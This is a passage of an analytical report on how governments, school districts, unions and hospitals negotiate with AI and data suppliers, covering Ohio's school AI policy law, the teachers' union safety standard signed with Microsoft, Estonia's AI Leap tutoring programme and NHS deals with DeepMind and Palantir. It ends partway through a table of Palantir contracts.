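House Bill 96, Ohio's two-year budget, added a short section on AI to the state's education law in 2025. *AI in Education* (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025) reprints the section alongside the department's model policy. The department had to publish the model by 31 December 2025. By 1 July 2026, every school district, STEM school and community school (Ohio's term for charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of districts) had to adopt an AI policy, either its own or the department's.

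The law does not prescribe what a policy must contain or require schools to teach or use AI, as the law firm KJK notes in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026). KJK calls Ohio the first state to turn advice on AI into a legal duty for schools, but Axios reported in *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* that Tennessee had a similar mandate.

According to Axios, more than 200 chief executives signed a letter in May 2025 urging states to require AI and computer science classes for high school graduation. That would probably have created steady demand for AI products, whereas requiring a written policy creates very little.

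The section itself provides no money, which makes it the clearest unfunded mandate among these cases. Adopting a policy costs little, because a board can use the department's text as written, usually after two public readings and a vote. The main cost comes later, if the district does what the policy commits it to: run a standing workgroup on AI, vet every tool, train staff and review the policy often. A district that must find the staff time for this in its general budget will welcome a free product that comes with free training.

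### Who wrote the model policy

In February 2024, InnovateOhio, a state government initiative, launched an AI toolkit for schools with the AI Education Project (aiEDU), a nonprofit. Jon Husted, Ohio's lieutenant governor at the time and later a US senator, then convened the AI in Education Coalition. In November 2024 the coalition recommended that every district establish an AI policy, and the legislature made this law the following year. The department then wrote the model policy, the easiest one for districts to adopt, using the toolkit as a foundation and the coalition's work as a guide.

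Educators, businesses, nonprofits and state leaders sat on the coalition. The department says in *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026) that it incorporated feedback from each group. But it does not name the businesses or aiEDU's funders in the policy, so a school board can't tell whether an AI supplier helped shape the rules for AI suppliers. The department could settle this by listing the contributors and their funders alongside the policy.

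The department took its definition of AI from federal law, its definition of generative AI from the Ohio Administrative Code, and its definition of an AI tool from a sample policy by the Ohio School Boards Association.

### Clauses that affect suppliers

Several clauses in the model restrain suppliers, who must comply with the district's standards and with state and federal law on data protection, ethical use and accessibility. An AI tool may use only the data it needs, and staff and pupils may not use tools that the district has not approved. The district must also consider cost when it evaluates a tool.

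Other clauses are more helpful to AI companies. A board that adopts the model declares that it will "responsibly integrate AI", including in "relevant curriculum". A board that copied the text just to meet the deadline therefore committed to bringing AI into lessons, which the legislature had not required. Under the model, the workgroup should also include outside representatives "such as local businesses". The model has no rule against appointing someone who sells AI to the district, though a district's general conflict-of-interest rules may cover that.

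One clause bars teachers from setting an assignment that requires a tool the district cannot provide. This protects pupils whose parents can't pay for a subscription. But a district that wants pupils to use AI in their assignments then has to supply the accounts, and a free licence is the cheapest way to do so.

The model policy's biggest gap is in contract terms. It doesn't require suppliers to promise not to train on pupils' data, and it doesn't cover moving data to a rival or the price after a free period. KJK recommends that districts make suppliers agree not to train on their data, to return or delete records when the contract ends, and to give notice of breaches. KJK sells policy reviews to districts, so it has an interest in finding faults, but the protections it recommends are ordinary.

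Ohio's Senate Bill 29, in force since October 2024, makes a school district the sole owner of the education records that a technology company handles for it under contract. With narrow exceptions, the company may not sell or share the records or use them for commercial purposes. These protections depend on a contract, so a teacher who pastes a pupil's records into a free public chatbot may be giving them to a company that has no agreement with the district.

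Privacy rules can therefore push districts towards suppliers they already have. A company that already has a district contract can often add an AI product under similar privacy terms, while a new rival has to negotiate new terms. Columbus City Schools made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service, and it has no agreement that would let staff use the consumer version of ChatGPT with pupils' data. The choice is reasonable on privacy grounds, and Microsoft did not need to influence any policy to benefit from it.

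KJK also criticises the model policy for not addressing AI detectors, which estimate whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay. The firm cites a Stanford-led study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-written. A district could adopt the model policy in full and still discipline pupils based on a detector's result.

KJK's main complaint is about special education. A federal appeals court whose rulings bind Ohio held that a school district had failed a dyslexic student who graduated with good marks but still could not read properly. Tools including a chatbot had done his written work. The model policy puts special education staff on the workgroup and suggests that districts review their related policies, but it offers no guidance on when AI helps a student like him and when it hides the problem.

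This does not amount to capture of standards. Businesses had a say in the policy, but a state department wrote it, and the clauses that help suppliers are mild. The department also had an innocent reason to leave things out, because it needed a short text that very different school boards could accept. Evidence that an AI supplier had drafted or paid for particular clauses would change this assessment.

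### A union academy with company money

The American Federation of Teachers' (AFT) financial link to AI companies is much more open. In July 2025 the union launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. THE Journal's *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (2025) valued the initiative at $23 million and reported that all AFT members would get free training and teaching materials, starting with school staff. Over five years, that is $4.6 million a year, or less than $3 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. The sum is small for the companies, but the academy would have to find another funder if they withdrew.

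The union says its members run the academy. Its *National AI Academy FAQs* (2025) described the academy as "built by and for members", who were shaping the curriculum and testing the tools. A blog post, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), objected that the partners had published neither their contracts nor a full account of the money, goods and services they exchanged. Without those documents, members could not check what the companies were getting in return.

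Despite its agreement with Microsoft, the union has pushed for limits on AI in schools. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for bans on screens up to second grade, on AI in elementary school, and on companion chatbots for children under 16. The elementary school ban would block some of the free Copilot access that Microsoft had promised to pupils from kindergarten up. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, supports New York's moratorium.

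### What Microsoft agreed to

On 7 September 2026, Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract of about 30 pages based on ten principles. They announced it two days later, about a week after New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI.

Microsoft's main promise is not to use anything that pupils or staff enter into its educational AI products, or anything the products produce in reply, to train, test or improve an AI model. The promise also covers data that Microsoft had already collected and data from which it has removed names, and it still applies after the agreement ends.

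An exception for protecting pupils lets Microsoft process data to detect or prevent harm such as self-harm, grooming, bullying or threats of violence, and to deal with security problems. If a pupil tells a homework assistant that she wants to hurt herself, Microsoft can analyse the message, keep it for as long as is reasonably needed to detect or prevent harm, and use it to improve the software that detects such messages. It can't use the message to make the assistant better at teaching or to build a profile of her. If anyone questions the use, Microsoft has to show that it met these conditions. A complete ban would have been easier to enforce, but it would have stopped Microsoft from improving software that might alert an adult to a child in danger.

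Telemetry is a bigger weakness. This is technical data about how people use a product, without anything that could reasonably identify them. Microsoft may use it for "product improvements", but not to train generative models, profile users or target advertising. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points to research in which AI models re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data by combining background facts, writing style and other clues. The risk is lower here because pupils' essays shouldn't count as telemetry. But Microsoft first decides what counts, and a district would struggle to check that decision.

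Microsoft may not sell pupils' or teachers' data, or use it for advertising, research or product development. It may share the data only to provide the service, obey the law or keep minors safe. The ban on sale is permanent, like the ban on training.

The clause on emotional dependency prohibits features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency". It also prohibits features that simulate friendship, encourage pupils to disclose sensitive information, or keep them engaged for longer than the task requires. Because the clause refers to what features are "designed" to do, a chatbot that Microsoft presented as a friend would clearly break the rule, but a homework assistant that a lonely pupil came to treat as a friend might not.

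The agreement also lets a district export its data for free at any time in standard formats, and it prohibits Microsoft from creating barriers that make it materially harder or more expensive to switch suppliers. Ohio's model policy has nothing comparable. However, the agreement doesn't limit what Microsoft can charge when a free period ends.

### Gaps in coverage

The standard applies only to AI products designed and marketed primarily for education and used under an agreement between the school and the company. It excludes general-purpose software for productivity, collaboration, communication, search and cloud computing, even when schools license it. Much of what Microsoft sells falls into these categories. It isn't clear which versions of Copilot the standard covers, and the agreement doesn't include a list of products. Columbus, which chose Copilot as its main AI service, would need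 to find out whether its version is covered before relying on these terms.

The standard could affect three teachers differently if each pasted a pupil's essay into an AI product. Ms Adams uses an assistant designed for schools, and her district has added the standard to its contract, so the company is barred from training on the essay and the district can seek damages if it does. Mr Brown uses an AI feature in an ordinary word processor, so the standard probably doesn't apply, although his district's existing privacy terms may. Ms Clark signed up on her own for a free teacher account, and her district may have no contract with the company to add the standard to.

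Under the text of the agreement, districts also have to opt in, but Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, even if the district did nothing. K-12 Dive reported instead that districts could add the terms to new or current contracts without renegotiating. Microsoft could choose to apply the terms to every district, but a district that might want to enforce them would be much safer with them in its own contract.

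Take-up has been slow. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms, Keierleber reported on 2 December in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*.

### Audits and enforcement

The agreement's section on third-party audits mostly requires certificates. Microsoft must have, or be working towards, independent certification of its security, privacy and AI management, and an outside firm must test its defences every year. Microsoft does not yet have the AI management certificate, ISO 42001, and aims to get it by the end of 2027. The agreement lasts two years, so Microsoft may lack that certificate for about two-thirds of the term.

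These certificates don't show directly whether a pupil's essay ended up in a training set. For that, the academy can ask a senior Microsoft officer to sign a yearly statement that the company has followed the rules. The heading reads "Annual Confirmation Required", but Microsoft has to provide the statement only "upon request". The academy should ask every year and publish the answer.

A stronger clause requires Microsoft to fund, within 12 months, a peer-reviewed study of how AI products in schools perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, and Microsoft may not influence or delay what they publish. These terms remove most of the reasons to distrust company-sponsored research, although Microsoft still funds the study.

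A district that has added the terms can cancel its contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The academy, by contrast, must discuss the problem with Microsoft, allow a reasonable time to fix it and refer disagreements to senior people on both sides. It can't expel Microsoft from the standard merely for not finishing the fix if the company is working on it diligently. But it can go straight to court for an order to stop serious, ongoing harm. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* reduces this to a promise that companies fix violations "or AI use is paused or ended", which makes enforcement sound much more automatic than it is.

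Microsoft can also leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. The permanent bans would continue, and terms already in a district's contract should too. Districts that had not yet added those terms might lose the chance.

### Fairplay's objection

Fairplay, an advocacy group, applauded the unions but considered the agreement a poor substitute for legislation. Its director, Josh Golin, argued in a statement carried by Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* that the deal leaves schools to enforce the contract when regulators should be doing it. He wants a law that sets industry-wide standards and lets state attorneys general and private individuals sue.

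Golin is right about the burden on districts. Any misuse of data would happen inside Microsoft's systems, where a district can't see it. A district that did find out would have to pay lawyers to challenge one of the world's richest companies. An attorney general could demand documents and act for every district in the state.

He also complained that the deal does not address whether pupils should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools, and Golin said there was no evidence that such products are effective teaching tools for children. That claim is slightly overstated, since the Stanford review includes at least one positive result from American high schools.

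AFT made its own case the same day, quoting Weingarten as saying that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". Mulgrew stressed that districts could now end agreements and seek damages from companies that broke the rules. That is a fair reason to see the standard as more than another pledge, but it doesn't help a district that can't afford to sue.

AFT also said there were no "meaningful" federal or state rules on AI in schools when it acted, which is too sweeping. Ohio's Senate Bill 29 already bars suppliers from selling pupils' records, and New York state requires suppliers to sign agreements on pupils' data. These laws apply whether or not a company volunteers. The standard goes further than Senate Bill 29 by explicitly banning AI training and companion features, and districts in states with weaker laws can use it.

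Both sides want legislation. According to Sparks, Weingarten promised to "keep fighting" for federal and state standards. Golin worries that the agreement will persuade policymakers that they no longer need to act. Spelhaug has described the agreement as something companies should do until lawmakers catch up, but Microsoft could take that position and still oppose a particular bill.

### Capture or its opposite

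The harshest version of the criticism comes from a partisan source. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with a company that funds its academy. That is true, and the link is even closer because the academy itself is the other party to the contract. A body that Microsoft helps to fund therefore sets the standard for Microsoft and can decide whether to expel it for breaking the rules, an arrangement well known for letting companies capture the standards meant to govern them.

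Capture also requires the rules to shift towards the industry's interests, but the rules on data moved against those interests when Microsoft accepted permanent limits that a district can enforce in court. The union's concern with AI safeguards also predates the companies' money. The union published nine principles on technology in schools in 2024, a year before the academy opened.

Microsoft did better on scope. The excluded products match its main lines of business, and an addendum exempts two of its public-speaking tools from the limits on data collection. The two sides appear to have really negotiated, each protecting what it cared about most.

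The ban on training may have required little change from the companies. By default, OpenAI already did not train on what school staff share with ChatGPT for Teachers, and Anthropic had made a similar promise for its teacher product. Schools gain mainly because a district can write the promise into its own contract instead of relying on terms that the company drafted. Microsoft also gains, because it could offer nervous school boards a contract backed by a teachers' union just after the two largest districts had restricted AI.

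On balance, the agreement is closer to the opposite of capture, since a body that depends on company money won binding terms from one of its funders. If Microsoft breaks those terms, the academy would have to punish a company that helps fund it, and it might be tempted to accept a weak remedy. AFT could reduce that temptation by giving the decision to a panel with no company funding and by publishing the academy's contracts with its funders.

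### Where the companies stand in December 2026

| Company | Founding partner of the academy | Position on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Signed in September; available to districts from 1 November |
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed; in effect from 10 November |
| OpenAI | Yes | Negotiating in September; no deal announced by early December |
| Google | No | Has not joined; in dispute with districts over AI in its software |

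Anthropic's agreement applies to its existing contracts with school districts, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reported that it applies automatically where districts use Claude for Teachers, the company's free product for school staff. But the National Academy for AI Instruction used the same opt-in wording in Anthropic's agreement as in Microsoft's, so a district would again be wise to put the terms in its own contract.

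Claude for Teachers shows why district contracts matter. Anthropic launched it in July 2026, and teachers can sign up individually until 30 June 2027 for a year of free access, Education Week reported. The company hopes to keep it free after that. In August, it clarified that teachers who upload pupils' work might break the main federal law on student records unless their district has approved it, according to Sparks. A teacher who signed up individually may therefore still need the district's permission for an obvious use such as giving feedback on an essay.

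The drafters used one of OpenAI's services as their example of a product that stores no data, so OpenAI was probably part of the plan from early on. Weingarten said in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to sign, but only Anthropic has done so.

Google matters more to most schools than any of them, because it is the leading supplier of education technology in the United States. Keierleber reports that Los Angeles disabled AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. Google then told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. The union's standard excludes search products, so it would probably not resolve this dispute even if Google signed it.

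## Estonia's negotiated national school programme

Estonia negotiated for all its upper secondary schools together, through a foundation it set up with private donors. It had researchers help adapt ChatGPT before giving it to students. American school districts mostly accept or refuse AI products individually, on terms that a company has offered or a union has negotiated.

### The foundation and its money

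President Alar Karis launched the programme, AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), in February 2025. He compared it to Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. The Ministry of Education and Research and the president's digital council developed the plan with help from entrepreneurs including Taavet Hinrikus, Jaan Tallinn and Kaarel Kotkas, according to the ministry's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). That spring the government and private founders created the AI Leap Foundation to run the programme, with Ivo Visak, a former head teacher, as chief executive.

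The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The ministry paid half, and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia were to provide the rest. Smaller donors included a property company that gave €3,700. According to Ülemiste City, the business district that company runs, the state matches every private euro only as long as the private sector thinks the programme is necessary and pays its share. Schools therefore depend on donors' goodwill as well as on OpenAI's prices.

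Donors may already be behind on their half of the budget, which would be €2 million. In his slides on the pilot year, *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*, Visak (2026) put private support at "over €1 million" from more than 30 supporters. He may have left out the founders' contributions, or the programme may have spent less than planned.

Schools and students pay nothing for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions. OpenAI (2025) promised the programme technical support and "cost-effective pricing" rather than free access, but did not give the price. The whole budget is about €160 for each of the roughly 25,000 students and teachers, and it also has to cover training and staff. A full year at $20 a month, the cheapest commercial rate that Ask Sage quoted to the US government, would cost more than that. So either the discount is large or the programme doesn't pay for every account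 all year.

Estonia appears to be buying the product with public money and donations, while OpenAI contributes a discount and some staff time. Unlike the American agencies that paid a dollar, the ministry had to secure more than a token sum from the start. The price could still rise steeply after the pilot, since neither OpenAI nor the ministry has announced what it will be.

### A small country's bargaining position

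The ministry began by talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reported that by October 2025 it had agreements with OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. It had also approached the French developer Mistral because it wanted a European alternative. Riin Saadjärv, who leads the ministry's work on education technology, said that Mistral's product was not ready but that Estonia would negotiate with any European company whose model met its criteria.

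Twenty thousand students are a tiny market for OpenAI, but Estonia could offer it the chance to supply a whole country's schools. OpenAI called this a "world-first initiative" and later used it as a model for deals with other governments. Having this to offer probably helped Estonia get engineers and researchers as well as accounts. The next small country to ask will have less to offer because its national deployment won't be the first.

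The government had planned to give students access to AI applications in September 2025, but students did not get it until late January 2026. Schools had no legal basis for using the applications in formal teaching, and data protection rules for minors also prevented their use until an amendment in December. Teachers had received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August, with training. The delay gave them several months with the tools before students got access, and gave the foundation time to test its app with about 900 students.

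### A tutor on top of ChatGPT

The app, now called Iti, uses ChatGPT Edu but is supposed to behave like a tutor. Apolitical gives the example of a student who asks for an essay on the Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes it, but the app asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, so that the student has to think about the task before getting help.

Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the programme continuously tests the app against them. For example, the app should help students plan, prompt them to find their own mistakes and ask them to explain their reasoning. It keeps its answers short and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. The Estonian Language Institute, a state body, separately tests how well different models handle Estonian language, culture and safety, and plans to extend the tests to school subjects.

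This work could make it easier to change supplier. Slides by Visak (2025) list developing a "master prompt", presumably standing instructions that the model follows in every conversation. If OpenAI doubled its price, the foundation could give the same instructions to Gemini, score its answers against the 19 criteria and run the language tests. Gemini would probably need different wording to behave the same way, but the foundation would know what it wanted and how to check for it. It already has to do much of this whenever OpenAI changes its model. A school that had bought ordinary ChatGPT accounts would first have to work out what a good replacement looked like.

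Other parts would be harder to move. Students' conversations are stored in OpenAI's system, and teachers have learned its menus and would have to rebuild any custom chatbots they have made there. It is also unclear who owns the adapted app, since OpenAI helped build it. If the contract gives OpenAI rights over the instructions, the foundation might have to rewrite them.

There is also no public sign that AI Leap has moved its students from one model to another. In October 2025 the ministry planned to let students choose between ChatGPT and Gemini, and some schools were piloting each. Visak's 2026 slides mention learning apps for both, but give usage figures only for ChatGPT. The agreement with Google should help the foundation negotiate with OpenAI. The foundation could find out how difficult and expensive switching is by having a few schools change models for a term, and it could run this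 trial cheaply while both contracts are in force.

### Training, research and private messages

OpenAI and Google agreed to store students' data in agreed data centres and not to train their models on it. Visak told the trade publication GovInsider that the data stays in Europe, Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

Visak also said that a recent law treats a student's conversations with AI as private correspondence. Teachers may not read them without explicit consent, even if the student has written something alarming. He has noticed that students use AI as a kind of diary, mixing homework with personal troubles. The app is therefore supposed to recognise warning signs and direct the student to Estonian support services. Microsoft's agreement with the American teachers' union, by contrast, lets the company analyse messages to detect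 or prevent harm. Estonian students get more privacy, but their safety depends more on how well the model responds.

The ban on training does not stop OpenAI from learning from the programme. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI on how the app affects learning, using students' chat logs and standardised tests. A researcher might read a conversation to see whether the app's questions helped the student solve an equation. This does not adjust the model, as training on the conversation would, but OpenAI can use the findings to design its next product.

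When it launched its programme for governments, OpenAI (2026) wrote openly that national research could inform "future technology design". The American union's agreement is stricter, barring Microsoft from using pupils' data for research or product development. In return, Estonia will learn whether the app works, which no American district will learn from a free licence.

The terms published so far leave unclear whether OpenAI's researchers can read identifiable conversations or see only Tartu's results. This matters more once the law treats the conversations as private correspondence. Visak acknowledged a "bigger philosophical debate" about whether researchers may ethically use them. The foundation could settle much of the argument by publishing the research agreement and the student consent form.

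### How many students use it

By March 2026, about 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. Visak's slides give fuller figures for May, including the foundation's targets.

| May 2026, ChatGPT only | Students | Teachers | Target for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 19,674 (100%) | 5,174 (100%) | 75% |
| Opened an account | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) | 80% |
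| Used it that month, as a share of accounts opened | 5,705 (46%) | 2,113 (54%) | 60% |

Invitations exceeded their target, but accounts opened and monthly use fell short among both students and teachers. Only 29% of invited students used the app that month, compared with the 48% implied by the targets for accounts and monthly use. Regular use may also have declined. In March, just under half of account holders used the app every week, but by May only a similar share used it at least once a month. Exams or the approaching summer may explain some of this.

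In the same month, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. That is roughly the number invited, and about three and a half times the number who used the app in May. Like OpenAI's figure, American officials' count of 3.5 million federal employees with AI does not measure how many use it.

Apolitical reports that weekly active teachers across ChatGPT and Gemini rose from 1,456 in December to 3,523 in March. It also reports that 71% of about 4,900 teachers, or about 3,480, had activated their accounts. The March figure is higher than the number of teachers with activated accounts, so it probably counts some teachers twice, once for each product.

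Apolitical describes early student reactions as positive, and the 900 students who tested the app before its release liked getting questions instead of ready answers. A survey of 182 students in spring 2026 was much less favourable, with overall satisfaction at 3.07 against a target of 4.2. Only 20% would actively recommend the app, and the net score of −27.5 implies that between 47% and 48% were on the negative side. Students complained that the app asked too many questions and that its default to Estonian confused them when they were learning other languages. Some said ordinary ChatGPT was better. The survey is small and may overstate the dislike, but low use also suggests that students dislike the app.

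These complaints are partly a sign that the design works as intended, because a student who wants a finished essay will resent a tutor. They also show the main limit of Estonia's negotiations. A student who gives up on the app can use the same phone to open the free consumer version of ChatGPT, which the 19 criteria and the foundation's data terms don't cover. Estonia already had about one ChatGPT account for every four citizens before the programme began. Even if the foundation becomes less dependent on OpenAI, its students' habits may not change.

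A participant in the student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April. The resulting article, *Tehisaru* (2026), published in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes a wide gap between the schools and reports that people in some schools could not even create an account. The foundation had trained two lead teachers in every school to prevent this.

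Teachers have taken to AI more readily. Of the almost 800 teachers who answered a spring survey, 95% had used AI at work, mostly ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Between autumn and spring, the share who had changed the homework they set because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who had changed how they assess students from 29% to 31%. These are modest changes for a year of training, and teachers who did not answer the survey may have changed less.

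### The learning study

According to Visak's timetable, interim results from the trial are due in the 2026/27 school year and the full findings in 2027/28. Earlier accounts gave 2026 as the date for findings. Until the results appear, the programme can show who uses the app but not whether anyone learns more with it. Seven mathematics teachers interviewed for Kivi's master's thesis said that students often use AI simply to get answers quickly, a habit the app is supposed to break.

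Low use will make the trial harder to interpret. If the app raised the marks of students who used it by five points, but only 29% used it, the average for everyone with access would rise by less than 1.5 points. The researchers could compare users with non-users, but students who choose a demanding tutor may be more motivated to begin with. Visak says the study covers more than 9,000 students, while OpenAI says more than 20,000, perhaps because OpenAI counts everyone who was offered the app.

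OpenAI also helped to make the measuring instrument, the "Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite". OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* says the company created it with Tartu and Stanford because most existing methods look at narrow results such as test scores. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. It also points out that an earlier OpenAI trial, which OpenAI summarised as showing "promising gains", found gains in microeconomics but not in neuroscience.

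The suspicion is reasonable, though it doesn't discredit the Estonian trial. An exam can't measure whether a student has become more persistent or better at planning, so researchers need other measures. The trial also uses standardised tests, and university researchers lead it. It would be more convincing if they published their choice of main outcomes before analysing the data and could release bad results without OpenAI's approval. Microsoft accepted a similar condition for the study it must fund under the union agreement. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), OpenAI says it is committed to sharing the Estonian findings publicly and will eventually release the suite for others to use.

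### Expansion in 2026/27

In September 2026, AI Leap began expanding to vocational schools and new upper secondary students, with a plan to cover another 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers. Up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which take pupils up to about age 16, are also due to get tools and training, but their pupils can't use the app yet. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) quotes Visak as saying that these pupils already use AI "massively", and reports that some people find the approach too hesitant. The programme's approach is much more cautious than Microsoft's promise of free Copilot to American children from kindergarten up.

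The funding rule will be harder to meet as the programme grows. If each student and teacher cost as much as in the pilot year, a programme for about 58,000 students and 8,000 teachers would need roughly €10.5 million, excluding basic-school teachers. Donors would have to provide more than €5 million of that. The actual cost should be lower because the app and much of the training material already exist. But the price of the licences will matter more as those one-off costs shrink, and OpenAI will know that tens of thousands more people expect the service.

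The foundation commissioned a risk analysis from a group led by the University of Tartu's ethics centre, which included a legal adviser from the European Commission's AI Office. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), a press release from AI Leap, lists rising costs, data leaks, service interruptions and dependence on outside suppliers among the 12 risks the group identified. The group also warned that foreign models may not fit the Estonian curriculum or culture. The analysis came a year after teachers had started using the products, too late to shape the original contracts, though it could still improve the programme.

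### Kazakhstan and OpenAI's other partners

OpenAI later launched a wider programme, Education for Countries, at Davos in January 2026. It offers governments ChatGPT Edu, training, certificates and joint research. Estonia joined with Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and a group of Italian university rectors. Singapore joined in May.

Kazakhstan's scheme is much larger than Estonia's and centres on teachers. OpenAI reported in May that ChatGPT Edu was in use across all 20 regions and that over 84,000 educators had completed training. It also reported that 44,000 active educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, an average of about 34 each, or one or two per working day. Nine in ten of the educators surveyed called the product useful for work, but OpenAI did not say how many responded or who chose the respondents.

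These figures all come from the supplier. OpenAI's update also leaves out who paid for Kazakhstan's licences, how long they last and what they will cost afterwards. The accounts could be a gift, a discounted purchase or a third party's purchase, and each would leave the government in a different position at renewal. Estonia's foundation publishes its targets and admits when it misses them, while OpenAI, as one would expect from a company recruiting more countries, includes only successes in its update.

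Its reports on the other members are hard to compare. For Jordan, it counts over a million students who have "engaged" with an AI assistant called Siraj, which could mean asking a single question. For Greece, it describes a competition for start-ups and gives no results from schools. Educators in Slovakia reported saving around five hours a week, while Estonian teachers reported saving 1.8 hours in AI Leap's own survey. Both figures are users' own guesses, and the two groups may do different work, but a ministry planning its budget would be wise to start from the lower one.

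Singapore comes closest to Estonia's approach. Its education ministry has explored tools from several suppliers, and OpenAI supports applications that the ministry and the government's technology agency build themselves. In Slovakia, a ministry team used OpenAI's AI agents for a more sensitive task, drafting revised professional standards for teachers, linked to the national framework for AI skills. OpenAI says the agents did months of work in hours. Officials still decide what the standards require, but they need to check any passages on how teachers should use AI for assumptions that favour OpenAI.

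## Free software and patient data in the NHS and in a US Medicare pledge

Estonia settled where its students' data would go before students could use the app. The Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs London hospitals, was much less careful in 2015, when it gave a Google company the records of about 1.6 million patients to help test a free app.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The company was DeepMind, a London AI developer that Google had bought the year before. Its app, Streams, was meant to alert doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. On 30 September 2015 the trust signed an agreement with Google UK, an affiliate of DeepMind. The trust got the app free, and DeepMind was able to develop it in a hospital. Tom's Hardware's *Royal Free, DeepMind Patient Data Sharing Deal Violated UK's Data Protection Law* describes the arrangement as a five-year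 deal. The records were partial but identifiable, and covered people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.

There is a medical argument for giving a kidney app what looks like an absurd number of records. Doctors spot kidney injury by comparing a new blood test with earlier ones, and any former patient might come back. That argument works best for an app already in use on the wards, but HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) explains that the trust had supplied these records for clinical safety tests. Someone who goes to hospital with a broken wrist expects the staff to read their notes, but doesn't expect a technology company to use those notes to test software.

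On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Among other failings, the trust had not adequately told patients about the test, according to the announcement in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017).

The ICO ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind. The law puts most of the responsibility on the body that decides how to use personal data, even if a supplier does all the technical work. A hospital that accepts free software therefore takes on a legal risk that it may not have the lawyers to assess.

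The ICO did not fine the trust but asked it to sign an undertaking to change its practices, which allowed Streams to keep using the data. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubts that the ICO could have imposed a fine, because it would have had to show that the failure was likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

Google later moved Streams into its own health division, and in 2021 it announced it would retire the app. Under data protection law, a hospital can require a supplier to delete or return its records when a service ends. A patient sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had shared, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim go ahead.

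Streams shows that a supplier may stop supporting free software, a risk that is almost the opposite of lock-in. A supplier that earns nothing from a product has little reason to keep it going, and the hospital may have to replace it at a time the supplier chooses.

### Palantir's £1 contract

Palantir, a US data analytics company, also began its work for the NHS at a nominal price. In February 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Downing Street held a meeting to ask technology companies how they could help. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, described the meeting to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said Palantir offered to bring the NHS's scattered data together for free, and charged £1 only because the company had to be on a payment system before the contract could start. He called the arrangement, in effect, a three-month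 trial.

Palantir was courting the NHS months before the pandemic. On 2 July 2019, Mosley hosted a dinner for David Prior, the chair of NHS England, which runs the health service nationally. Prior thanked him and invited him to get in touch with ways to "structure and curate our data", according to emails in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given ‘emergency’ Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021). In January 2020, Prior and several NHS experts saw a demonstration in San Francisco of Foundry, the software that Palantir would supply two months later.

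Foundry ran the NHS's Covid-19 data store, and a series of paid deals followed. The first two prices in the table below come from the Bureau, and the others come from official notices: Contracts Finder (2020), NHS England's *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023), Contracts Finder (2023) and NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023).

| Start | Value | Purpose | Form of competition |
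|---|---|---|---|
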